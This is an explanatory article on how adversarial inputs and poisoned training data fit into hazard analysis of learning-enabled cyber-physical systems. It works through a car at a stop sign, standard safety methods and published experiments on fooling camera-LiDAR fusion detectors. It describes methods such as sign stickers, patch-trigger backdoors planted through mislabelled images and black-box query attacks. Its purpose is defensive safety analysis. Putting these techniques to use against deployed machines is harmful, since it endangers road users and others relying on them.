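# Adversarial Inputs and Poisoned Training Data in the Safety Analysis of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems

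## Learning-enabled systems and how their hazards are analysed

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine under computer control, such as a car with automatic braking, a drone, an insulin pump or a robot submarine. It is learning-enabled if engineers trained at least one of its components on data instead of writing out the rules. Most trained components handle perception, which means turning camera images or other sensor readings into a report such as "pedestrian ahead". Some also choose actions. Safety analysis aims to find out, before anyone gets hurt, how such a machine could do harm and what would prevent it. It has traditionally dealt with accidents, in which a part wears out, a design contains a mistake or an operator misreads a display. Training on data gives attackers two more ways to cause harm. They can alter a component's input so that it makes a mistake (an adversarial input),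 or they can tamper with the data it learns from (data poisoning).

Researchers define "learning-enabled system" differently. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, apply the term to any system with embedded machine-learning components, and their example is an autonomous aviation system. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe systems that use learning algorithms to keep improving over time. The broader definition is better for safety purposes because it includes a car whose sign classifier was frozen at the factory. That car learns nothing on the road, but someone could still have poisoned the images used to train the classifier.

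These components are hard to analyse because nobody can fully specify what they should do. An engineer can specify the pressure at which a relief valve must open, but no one can specify by hand how to recognise a person in a camera image. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) points out that engineers then have neither a sound and complete set of requirements nor adequate means of checking the learned model. The usual response is to base the safety case mainly on another part of the system that engineers can inspect.

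### Data in operation and in development

In operation, data passes from a sensor to a trained component, then to a planner, and then to an actuator such as a brake or rudder. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) traces this path through an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. The vehicle's camera sends images to a computer, where software prepares them and an object-detection network called YOLO locates the dock. The planner uses that location to compute a route. The vehicle's movement changes the next image, and the cycle repeats.

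A correct planner in such a chain can still produce a dangerous command. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) treats a medical controller as two algorithms in sequence, a learned one that interprets the data and a control algorithm that selects the treatment action. The argument that the control algorithm is safe rests on the explicit assumption that the learned algorithm's output is safe, which a separate argument has to support. An attacker can therefore cause unsafe treatment by making the learned algorithm err, without altering the control algorithm.

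The other path is through the development process, in which people collect data, label it (for example, as a picture of a stop sign or a speed limit sign), train a model on it, evaluate the model on further data and deploy it. Qi, Dong and colleagues draw this process as a spiral because data gathered in operation can be used to train the next version. A software update then installs that version on machines already in use.

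Ordinary mistakes can also enter during development. In the underwater vehicle's analysis, low detection accuracy can result from a person mislabelling images or from images too incomplete to label. The 2023 paper gives an example from automatic emergency braking in which the component was trained by reinforcement learning. If a developer leaves a secondary goal out of the reward, the trained component can send the wrong braking signal. Watching the car on the road would reveal the bad braking but not its cause. Yet only two of the 31 papers in that survey modelled the development process alongside operation.

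### A car at a stop sign

One example can explain most of what follows. A car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a junction with a stop sign. A camera photographs the road, a trained classifier labels the sign in each picture, and a planner commands the brakes when it receives the label "stop sign". All the numbers are illustrative.

At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres every second. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 13.9²/6, or about 32 metres, to stop. A half-second delay between the classifier's report and the start of braking adds another 7 metres, so the report must reach the planner by the time the car is 39 metres from the line. If the camera can resolve the sign from 60 metres away, the classifier has 21 metres in which to identify it correctly, which is 1.5 seconds, or fifteen images at ten a second. With an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared,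 the report could arrive as late as about 19 metres from the line. A single misread image therefore need not matter much, but an error that persists over the whole approach does.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as something unacceptable to the system's stakeholders, such as death or injury, property damage, a failed mission, or a leak of sensitive information. It defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For the car, the loss is a collision that injures someone, and the hazard is entering the junction without stopping. If the junction is empty, the hazard occurs without a loss. The distinction is useful because the car's designers have some control over whether it stops but none over who is crossing.

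A cause is any event or condition, accidental or deliberate, that brings about the hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "brake failure" as hazards, because naming a component narrows the search too early. Their advice was meant for accident analysis, but it also suits attacks. An analyst can naturally record a sign that somebody has covered with stickers under "enters the junction without stopping", but not under "camera failure".

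A mitigation is whatever makes the cause rarer or its consequences milder. In the underwater study the mitigations include a second, acoustic guidance system and a check for blank camera images. (That study uses "hazard" more loosely, for any source of potential harm, so its entries do not always match Leveson and Thomas's.)

Here are five causes of the car's hazard, three accidental and two deliberate:

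| Cause | Where it enters | What the planner receives | What is wrong in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | Operation, at the sensor | No sign, or an unreliable report | A dirty lens, nothing broken |
| A rare sign design | Development, in data collection | No sign, or the wrong one | Training images lacked the design |
| A failed camera | Operation, at the sensor | No report | Broken hardware |
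| An altered sign | Operation, in front of the sensor | No sign, or the wrong one | Nothing broken; the classifier misreads this sign |
| Poisoned training images | Development, in collection or labelling | The wrong sign, perhaps only under chosen conditions | The classifier has learned a false association |

A check for blank images would catch the failed camera and might catch a thick layer of dirt. It would miss the altered sign, because its image is sharp. The rare sign and the altered sign can also give the planner the same input, since it receives no "stop sign" report in either case.

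### Where the attacks enter

The two data paths match a division security researchers already use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on a model in training from attacks on a model in use.

Adversarial inputs arise during operation, when an attacker changes a sample so that a trained model misclassifies it. The taxonomy calls this attack evasion. In one experiment it describes, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier misread them. This matters to a hazard analyst because the stickers went on public signs, and nobody had to break into a vehicle or its software.

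Poisoning happens during development, when the attacker inserts or changes training samples. Vassilev and colleagues trace one well-known form to work from 2017, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class and then put any image containing the patch into it. This is a backdoor, and the patch is its trigger. For the car, it could mean a classifier that reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads those that carry a particular mark. Testing on ordinary pictures would probably not expose it. A backdoor also needs both paths, because the attacker corrupts the data in development and someone must later place the trigger in front of the camera.

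Hazard analysts have begun to include adversarial inputs and poisoned training data in their worksheets. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists threats to a car's perception module, including a sticker on another vehicle that makes the network report an empty road, and manipulated images that an attacker uploads to a training set. These are scenarios for analysis rather than recorded incidents. For evasion outside research settings, the American taxonomy highlights cases involving face recognition, phishing pages and malware, but none involving vehicles.

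### Six methods of analysis

Engineers had six systematic ways of searching for causes before anyone worried about poisoned data. Four come from general safety practice and two from the car industry. The analyst looks in a different place with each method, and the differences are easiest to see when all six are applied to the car at the stop sign.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, began in the chemical industry in the 1970s. A team of specialists agrees on the scope, divides the system into elements called nodes, and examines each node using a fixed list of guide words: no, more, less, part of, other than, early. The team combines a guide word with an attribute of the node to identify a deviation from the design intent, then looks for its causes, consequences and mitigations. At the link between the classifier and the planner, "no" gives a missing sign report, and "other than" gives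 a report of a speed limit where there should be a stop sign. The method is based on the assumption that hazards arise only from deviations from the design intent. For a trained component, the team must first decide what that intent was, even though no one could fully specify it.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components, identifies how each can fail, and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. The camera, for example, might deliver no image or a frozen one. Leveson and Thomas describe FMEA as treating component failure as the source of accidents and analysing components separately before combining the results. Their description is brief and they advocate a competing method, but the focus on component failure matters for the altered sign, where every component in the car may be working as built.

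In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the unwanted event and works backward to its causes. The car enters the junction without stopping if the planner never commands braking OR the brakes do not respond. If the car also carried a map of stop signs, the planner would lack a reason to brake only if the classifier missed the sign AND the map omitted it. With illustrative probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, both errors would occur together in 1 in 100,000 approaches. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two errors are independent. The calculation also requires a probability for every event in the tree, which is hard to estimate when someone chooses to cause the event.

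System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst defines losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of control loops, identifies commands that would be unsafe in a particular context, and constructs scenarios for how each could arise. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when needed, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or sustains it for too long or too short a time. In the handbook's aircraft example, an automatic brake controller fails to brake on landing, brakes during take-off, brakes too late after touchdown, or releases the brakes too soon. The planner at the stop sign can fail in much the same ways.

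STPA is attractive because it can identify hazards that arise without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave a false signal as the legs unfolded. The software interpreted this as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The noise was expected, but the software requirements did not cover it. Leveson and Thomas, who teach the method, also make the strong claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Drawing on a separate comparison, Qi, Conmy and colleagues judge HAZOP easier to conduct and clearer to communicate, so they chose it as their starting point.

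Carmakers also have to decide how much effort each hazard deserves. In hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 introduced, they rate how severe the injury could be (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter (exposure), and whether a driver or someone else could still avert the harm (controllability). They use these ratings to derive an integrity level and a safety goal. For the stop sign, severity is high because a car struck from the side protects its occupants poorly, exposure is high on any city route, and controllability depends on whether a driver is watching. Pavlitska and colleagues give controllability its worst rating for adversarial misclassification because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on.

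Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the counterpart in the car-security standard ISO/SAE 21434. The analyst first identifies the assets, or things of value that need protection. Here the asset would be the correctness of the sign report. The analyst then describes threat scenarios, each setting out how someone might compromise the asset, and rates the impact if they succeeded. Finally, the analyst rates attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack. For a stickered sign, this depends on what a person at the roadside would need to know, bring and do. The feasibility rating takes the place of a probability in a fault tree.

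## How an attack differs from a random failure

Some harm comes from random failures, which are hardware failures that happen at unpredictable times but at a rate reliability engineers can estimate. For example, a manufacturer with thousands of cameras in service can count how often their electronics fail. If one model fails once in a million hours on average, then 10,000 cars with one camera each, driven for an hour a day, will have three or four camera failures a year.

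Nobody can give such a rate for the other causes of the stop-sign hazard. A systematic fault is a flaw of specification, design or training that acts whenever its conditions occur. If the developers meant to train the classifier on every stop sign design in use but forgot a regional one, every car of that model will be prone to misread that design, regardless of the car's age. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the intended function that causes harm although nothing is broken. For example, a camera facing a low sun may not make out a sign, even if everyone did their job well. A malicious fault is one that a person introduces to harm the system or alter its behavior, such as a doctored sign or a poisoned set of training images.

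The boundary between systematic faults and functional insufficiencies depends on the specification. If the data requirements listed the regional sign, leaving it out was a systematic fault. If they only asked for "representative" images, the same gap looks more like an insufficiency. Since nobody can fully specify what a trained component should do, analysts will disagree about many cases. These disagreements are mostly harmless, but whether a fault is malicious matters more.

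### Malicious faults among the others

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a fault as the known or assumed cause of an error, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the system stops delivering correct service. For the car, a sticker on the sign is the fault, the label "speed limit" in the planner's memory is the error, and the failure occurs when the car does not brake. An error can also disappear without causing a failure, for instance if the next ten images are labelled correctly.

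An external fault can only do harm if the system has a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets an external one through. The sticker works because the classifier misreads signs with stickers. Avižienis and colleagues compare exploiting a vulnerability to physical interference entering a circuit that lacks shielding. The interference is unintentional, but it also does harm through an internal fault.

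"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" classifies faults by eight criteria: when they arise (development or use), where (inside or outside the system), cause (natural or human), medium (hardware or software), objective (malicious or not), intent (deliberate or by mistake), capability (accident or incompetence) and persistence (permanent or temporary). It lists 31 of the 256 possible combinations as likely. A random failure is usually natural and physical, while a systematic fault is human-made, non-malicious and introduced during development. Malicious faults are either harmful logic planted in the system or intrusion attempts from outside during use. A backdoor in a classifier fits the first group, alongside the "logic bombs" and "trapdoors" of older software. An altered sign is closer to an intrusion attempt, which in the paper can also involve physical means,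 such as warming a computer's memory with a hairdryer to get past its protections.

This scheme has no separate class for functional insufficiency. The closest class is a specification fault, where the system meets its specification but the result is still unacceptable. People may recognise such a fault only after it has caused harm.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler split between intentional failures, caused by an active adversary, and unintentional ones, in which a machine-learning system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". It lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones, the latter including untested conditions and ordinary image corruption such as fog or noise. The list omits broken hardware, so a hazard analyst cannot use the split on its own.

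One very useful column in the table by Siva Kumar and colleagues shows whether each attack involves a breach of access or authorisation in the technical sense. They answered no for seven of the eleven attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial objects in the physical world. A carmaker could therefore suffer either attack without a compromised password or anything unusual in its access logs.

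### Graffiti, pranks and labellers

These categories can be hard to apply to a real sign. Graffiti that happens to hide a stop sign, for example, was painted on purpose, but the purpose had nothing to do with cars. A malicious fault requires the objective of altering the system, so the paint is an external, human-made and non-malicious fault. If a human driver could still read the sign easily and the classifier cannot, the classifier has a weakness that an attacker could also use. If the paint covers the whole sign, no camera will help, and the car needs a map or a cautious planner. Siva Kumar and colleagues list a similar case, a stop sign knocked down by the wind, and classify it as incomplete testing. They take it from earlier work, which argued that a missing sign is a more realistic problem than an attacker who perturbs the model.

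A prankster's sticker is harder to place. Avižienis and colleagues word the definition of malice in two ways: once as the objective of causing harm to the system, and once as the objective of altering its functioning. Someone who puts up a sticker to see whether cars will miss the sign, and who wishes nobody ill, meets the second wording and arguably not the first. The second is better for hazard analysis. This person chose the sticker for its effect on the classifier and may well try another if it fails. (A prankster who sticks a cartoon on the sign without a thought for automated cars belongs with the graffiti painter.)

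Labellers raise the same problem during development. A labeller who clicks the wrong button has made a mistake. One who guesses at blurred images to meet a quota has made a bad decision, which is deliberate but not malicious. One who was never taught the difference between two signs has introduced an incompetence fault, a class that Avižienis and colleagues added because some harmful errors by well-meaning people are not accidents. One who was bribed has introduced a malicious fault. All four may produce the same file, with 200 stop signs labelled as speed limits, and the bribed labeller was authorised to edit it.

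The pattern of errors is a better clue to whether they are deliberate than any single label. Honest mistakes should cluster on images that are hard to read, while a bribed labeller's errors should fall wherever the briber wants them. The pattern can still mislead, because a labeller who misunderstands the instructions might label every defaced stop sign "other". The classifier would then learn to ignore defaced stop signs. This flaw is very similar to a backdoor, but nobody planned it, and anyone could trigger it by spray-painting a stop sign.

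An analyst often cannot infer the objective behind a fault from the fault itself. The analyst still needs to consider the objective, because it determines how often the fault will coincide with the conditions that make it dangerous.

### Choosing from the failure set

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in normal use. Write p(x) for the probability that the car's next encounter with a stop sign is of type x, where x covers the sign, the light, the weather and the whole approach. Let F be the failure set, the encounters in which the classifier errs badly enough for the car to enter the junction without stopping. The probability of an accidental failure in one encounter is then

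P(F) = Σ p(x), summed over every x in F.

Suppose the car meets some member of F once in 100 million encounters. A fleet that logs a billion encounters can expect ten failures.

An attacker chooses x deliberately rather than drawing it from this distribution. The attacker looks for one x in F that can be produced, and then produces it, regardless of p(x). An input that would occur by chance once in the lifetime of the fleet works as well as a common one. The attack succeeds at nearly every attempt, though rain, a bad angle or poor printing can spoil it.

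If a fraction a of all encounters involves an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability s, the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − a) · P(F) + a · s.

With s at 0.9, it takes only eleven attacked encounters in a billion to match the ten accidental failures. A hundred would produce 90 failures. These are small numbers for a physical object that stays where somebody put it. If 500 cars with the same classifier pass a doctored sign every day, one evening's work yields 500 attacked encounters by the following night. (All these figures are illustrative.)

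Safety analysis ordinarily relies on retraining, road testing and the chance that a failure does no harm, but all three help much less against an attacker. If retraining cuts the failure rate from one in 100 million encounters to one in 10 billion, accidents become a hundred times rarer, but the attacker is no worse off as long as one usable input remains. About 300 million test encounters without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that accidental failures are rarer than one in 100 million. That claim applies only to encounters drawn from the operational profile, not to ones that somebody has picked. When a car runs a stop sign by accident, the junction is usually empty. If another road user is in the way one time in twenty, ten accidental failures cause half a collision on average, whereas an attacker can choose a busy junction at rush hour.

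A failure set is not necessarily exploitable. Some members of F may require a rare combination of spray, glare and an unusual sign that no one could stage, and an attacker must first find a member they can use. A threat model describes what a given attacker could find and produce by stating their goal, knowledge, access and resources.

The fraction a is the other weak point, since nobody knows it. Some researchers assume a value. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, model random hardware failures in connected cars with a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for times to failure, and give attacks a rate as well. The number of attempts per unit of time follows a power law, α·t^β, which describes an attacker who speeds up. They use this curve to simulate the consequences of a late software patch. But its constants describe one imagined strategy,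 and an attacker who learns of a new weakness may act differently. This is why the security standard rates attack feasibility instead.

### Random noise and worst-case changes

The difference between random and deliberately chosen changes can also be measured for a single image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. The smallest change that alters the label is a step of length r straight to the nearest boundary.

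In so many dimensions, a step in a random direction almost always runs nearly parallel to the boundary, and typically only about 1/√d of its length points towards it. A random step must therefore be about √d times as long to cover the distance r. For this image, √d is about 388.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this for flat boundaries and extends it to curved ones, provided the boundary between any two neighbouring labels is smooth and nearly flat near the image. Length here means the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The noise must have a direction drawn uniformly at random, as if each pixel value varied independently. The result holds with high probability, but the guarantee for a single random direction is loose. At the setting plotted in the paper, the formula for a flat boundary puts the ratio between about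 0.3√d and 33√d, so the figure of 388 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

They also worked out a middle case, in which an attacker can optimise the change only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. The ratio then falls to √(d/m). Control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it from 388 to 10, so a change that is mostly random and only slightly adversarial can still be small. To test the formula, Fawzi and colleagues measured four image networks on 1,000 samples each, with m ranging from d down to d/100. The average ratio stayed within 10% of the prediction. For noise in a single random direction, they showed one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that the network took for an artichoke. The smallest worst-case change to the photograph was invisible, while the random noise was easy to see. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi,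 2018) later derived similar bounds for other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

A test that adds sensor noise to thousands of images and finds the labels steady gives a safety engineer little evidence about attacks, because the same classifier may fail under an adversarial change hundreds of times smaller. The result does not apply to every disturbance on a road. Dirt, fog and faded paint are structured, unlike uniform noise, and can be far more damaging than noise of the same size. A sticker is large, visible and confined to one patch, so the argument from the operational profile describes it better.

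### Two channels and one object

Engineers usually deal with an unreliable part by adding a second one. For example, a camera can be paired with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. If each channel misses an obstacle once in 1,000 demands, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in a million demands, 1,000 times less often than either channel alone.

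That factor depends entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Li and colleagues describe dependence with a copula, a function that joins two separate probabilities into a joint one. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the general limits on copulas allow a joint failure probability anywhere from zero to one in 1,000. It is zero if the channels never fail together and one in 1,000 if they always do. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, joint failure becomes more likely as the dependence parameter rises.

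Even slight dependence between the channels can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a common cause, such as freezing spray, that makes both fail. Both channels then fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Avižienis and colleagues call the resulting errors "multiple related errors" and give a burst of electromagnetic radiation as an example of a cause. An object built to deceive both the camera and the LiDAR is a deliberate common cause. Where such an object is present, the second channel adds no protection, and the joint probability of failure is the probability that the object works.

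Repeated images also give less protection against an attack than against random failures. The car at the stop sign had fifteen images in which to read the sign, but all fifteen showed the same sticker, so errors in reading them were not independent. If they had been independent, with a one-in-ten chance of error for each image, the car would practically never have misread all fifteen.

An attacker's task also depends on how the car combines its sensor data. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguish early fusion, which merges the sensor data before detecting objects, from late fusion, in which each sensor has its own detector and a rule reconciles the results. If the late-fusion rule is to brake when either of two detectors reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide an obstacle but only one to create a phantom.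 If the rule requires the detectors to agree, the reverse is true. Early fusion has no such rule to inspect, only a network that has learned how much weight to give each sensor. Khan and colleagues found that few of the 48 studies had examined fusion.

### Experiments on camera-LiDAR fusion

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, tested whether one object can go undetected by both cameras and LiDAR. They optimised the colours and shape of a digital traffic cone so that detectors would stop reporting it, limiting changes in shape to 10 centimetres. The target networks included two that fuse camera and LiDAR data, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. They optimised a separate cone for each network, using full knowledge of that network (a "white-box" attack). They then inserted the cone into recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, 6.5 metres ahead of the car. Of 450 test placements, they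 kept the 181 in which every detector recognised the unaltered cone. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 0.3 with the altered cone.

They also fed the altered cone to one sensor at a time and left the ordinary cone in the other's data:

| What showed the altered cone | DeepInteraction missed it | BEVFusion missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 181 of 181 | 44 of 180 |
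| LiDAR only | 51 of 181 | 116 of 180 |
| Both | 181 of 181 | 148 of 180 |

(One placement dropped out for BEVFusion on re-evaluation.) A fault tree that treated these sensors as two channels that must both fail would have been wrong, because neither network behaved like a pair of independent channels. DeepInteraction missed the cone every time its camera data changed, even though its LiDAR record of the cone was intact. BEVFusion depended more on the LiDAR than on the camera. An analyst could not have predicted which sensor mattered more just from knowing that the networks used fusion.

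As a control in the same study, Cui and colleagues gave the cone random colours that changed the image about as much, on a perceptual measure, as the optimised ones. DeepInteraction's average confidence was 0.54 for the ordinary cone, 0.56 for the randomly coloured one and 0.03 for the optimised one. The optimised colours alone had much less effect on BEVFusion, lowering its average confidence from 0.44 to 0.37.

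The study also covers BEVFormer, a camera-only network that combines the current image with a record of earlier ones. The attack succeeded in 129 of 181 placements when the current image showed the altered cone and the earlier ones showed the ordinary cone, and in 155 when all the images showed the altered cone. The earlier images therefore gave some protection, but only when they showed the ordinary cone.

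The experiments were run entirely in software, on a digital cone that the detectors had recognized with only modest confidence before the attack. Cui and colleagues leave building the cone and testing it with real sensors to future work. The results are good evidence that fusion networks lack the independence that would be assumed in a fault tree, but they tell us little about what a painted cone would do on a street.

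Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied the opposite deception, in which both sensors report an object that is not there. The imagined attacker projects light for the camera and sends false returns to the LiDAR, timed and aimed so that they agree. They simulated only the outcome, by pasting an image patch and a matching cluster of points into 400 recorded scenes from the KITTI dataset. Half the scenes had a phantom car and half had a phantom pedestrian, 20 to 40 metres ahead. A detector built on the PointPillars network reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), including 88% of those with a car and 83% of those with a pedestrian.

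This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The phantoms came from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so a detector that reported them was, in a sense, working properly. The experiment assumed that an attacker could create equally convincing data from the roadside, in sunlight, with both signals arriving within the same fraction of a second, which would be the hard part. The percentage also covers both insertions together, so it doesn't show how much agreement between the sensors contributed. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that agreement between two sensors does not prove that an object exists.

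Earlier attacks also targeted several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues describe experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously and got past the redundancy checks. They also describe "frustum attacks" by Hallyburton and colleagues, which are harder to detect because they keep false data consistent between camera and LiDAR. A 2021 attack called MSF-ADV shaped an object's surface to hide it from both camera and LiDAR. Cui and colleagues rebuilt this attack to compare it with their own altered cone. The rebuilt version hid a cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of placements but from BEVFusion in only 3%, while their own cone reached 81% against BEVFusion. The comparison may favor the newer method, because they had changed MSF-ADV to use a single shape for all scenes instead of one tailored to a particular scene. Still, a result against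 one fusion network clearly does not carry over to another.

### What systematic faults share with attacks

A safety engineer may object that systematic faults are not random either. When developers forget a regional stop sign, the fault has no failure rate. It causes the same error in every car, and a second copy of the classifier would make the same mistake. Safety engineers have controlled such faults for decades through careful specification, review and testing, and may ask why attacks need anything more.

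Much of the objection is right. An altered sign works by exploiting a vulnerability, which in a trained component is usually a systematic fault or a functional insufficiency. Removing that vulnerability helps prevent both accidents and attacks. A backdoor is in effect a systematic fault that somebody installed on purpose. Neither systematic faults nor attacks result from wear, and redundancy helps against them only if the channels are truly different. Engineers who already distrust failure rates for software therefore have most of the right habits for analyzing attacks.

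An attack differs from a random failure in how the dangerous conditions arise. The highway authority placed the regional sign without regard to the classifier's weakness. The developers can count such signs and, at least in principle, estimate how often cars will meet them. An attacker creates dangerous conditions because the weakness exists. If the developers remove one weakness, the attacker looks for another, whereas the placement of the regional signs does not change.

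*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) models this adaptation mathematically. It describes a car as a machine with six states, such as lane keeping, passing and parking, and an attacker who wants to force it into the stopped state. In each state the attacker can try to trick the trained components into a particular action, and succeeds with a known probability. If the trick fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. Standard methods for planning under uncertainty can then find the attacker's policy, a rule that gives the best attempt for every state.

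In an example from Choi and colleagues, a single phantom obstacle is enough to attack a car that tends to brake for obstacles. It doesn't work on a car tuned to drive around them, so the attacker simulates a blockage across several lanes instead. The best attack on a car in lane keeping can also depend on weaknesses in components that only operate while the car is slowing down or parking, which an analyst who examined only the lane-keeping components would miss. Choi and colleagues present the work as unfinished. They assume the attacker knows the whole state machine, and their examples are software configurations, not experiments on a vehicle.

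Repairing a weakness can reduce the risk from accidents more than the risk from an attacker who adapts. Suppose two weaknesses can each force a dangerous stop, one with probability 0.5 when its conditions occur and the other with probability 0.4. If accidents trigger both equally often, the average probability is 0.45. The engineers then reduce the first probability from 0.5 to 0.05, which halves the average for accidents to 0.225. The attacker, who had been using the first weakness, switches to the second and still succeeds with probability 0.4.

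## Threat models for trained components

To switch between two weaknesses, an attacker has to know about both and be able to exploit either. Few people could do that to a real car, so the analyst has to decide which attackers to plan for. The analyst records that decision in a threat model, which lists the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, access (what they can change), resources (money, skill, equipment and time) and timing (when they act).

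For the car at the stop sign, a threat model might describe someone who wants cars to enter the junction without stopping. This person knows which make of car uses the road but has never seen its software. They can reach the sign from the pavement, own a printer, and need ten minutes unobserved to put up a sticker, which they can't adjust as a car approaches. Another threat model might describe an employee of the firm that labels the training images, who acts a year before the car goes on sale and never visits the junction. Both people could cause the same hazard, but a defence against one, such as inspecting road signs or auditing labels, would not stop the other.

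### Knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but may be able to give it inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the trained parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and think the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

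The effort a black-box attack takes depends on what the attacker can observe. Recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the same taxonomy. An attacker who has bought the car's camera unit and can read its output could run 1,000 images through it in under two minutes, at ten a second. An attacker who can only watch whether a car stops gets one answer per approach. With an approach every two minutes, 1,000 answers would take 33 hours, and each would provide much less information than a classifier's output.

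Attackers can also avoid querying the target by developing the attack on a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the target. The substitute may be easy to get. According to MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organisations often train open-source architectures on their own data. A carmaker that does this may face a grey-box attacker even if it never publishes its model's parameters.

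### Access

Vassilev and colleagues, whose taxonomy comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list six capabilities an attacker might have. Three of them cover the main ways of reaching a trained component in a car:

| Access | Example at the stop sign | Closest NIST capability |
|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Changing images between the camera and the classifier | Testing data control |
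| Physical scene | Putting a sticker on the sign | Testing data control |
| Training data | Mislabelling some of the training images | Training data control |
| Supplied model | Hiding a backdoor in a network that the carmaker buys | Model control |
| Update channel | Sending cars an altered model in a software update | Model control |

The other three are control of the source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which applies when an attacker can supply training samples but someone else labels them.

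These categories are too coarse for a hazard analyst. Changing an image inside the car and putting a sticker on a sign both count as testing data control, but the first requires breaking into the car's electronics, while the second may require only reaching the sign. Vassilev and colleagues discuss physical attacks separately and note that they must still work when distance, angle and lighting change.

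An attacker with access to a system during operation can also influence its training. Engineers often retrain attack detectors in industrial plants on data from the running plant, because its normal signals drift. Manipulated sensor readings can therefore change what the next version of the detector accepts as normal.

### Gaps in the NIST and ATLAS catalogues

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no separate dimension for resources, so attacks that require very different amounts of time and equipment can fall in the same class. It also excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and leaves conventional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platform a model runs on, to older taxonomies.

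Both exclusions are reasonable in a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, but a hazard analyst needs what they leave out. For example, breaking into the update server is a conventional cyberattack, while distributing an altered model through it is an attack on machine learning. An analyst who used only the taxonomy would include the altered model but miss the break-in. The analyst would also miss the rare sign design that causes the planner to receive the same wrong report without an attacker.

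The sixteen tactics in the July 2026 release of ATLAS cover an attack from start to finish. Each is something the attacker is trying to do, such as gathering information, preparing the attack, gaining access or causing an impact. The tactic for gaining access to a model includes physical access to the place where the model's data is collected. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind ATLAS, also includes many ATLAS entries in D3FEND, its catalogue of defences. D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access* explains that an attacker with this access can carry out modified versions of attacks designed for digital access. D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures* lists printed patterns, disguises and decoys, along with laser pointers and light bulbs for disrupting sensors.

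ATLAS is less helpful about consequences. It defines impact as manipulating, interrupting, eroding confidence in or destroying AI systems and data, and refers to "business and operational processes" but does not mention injury. The examples in MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model* are malware detection, network scanning and biometric login. An analyst can take the earlier steps of a scenario from ATLAS but has to trace the rest, from the wrong output to the hazard, through the machine's control loop.

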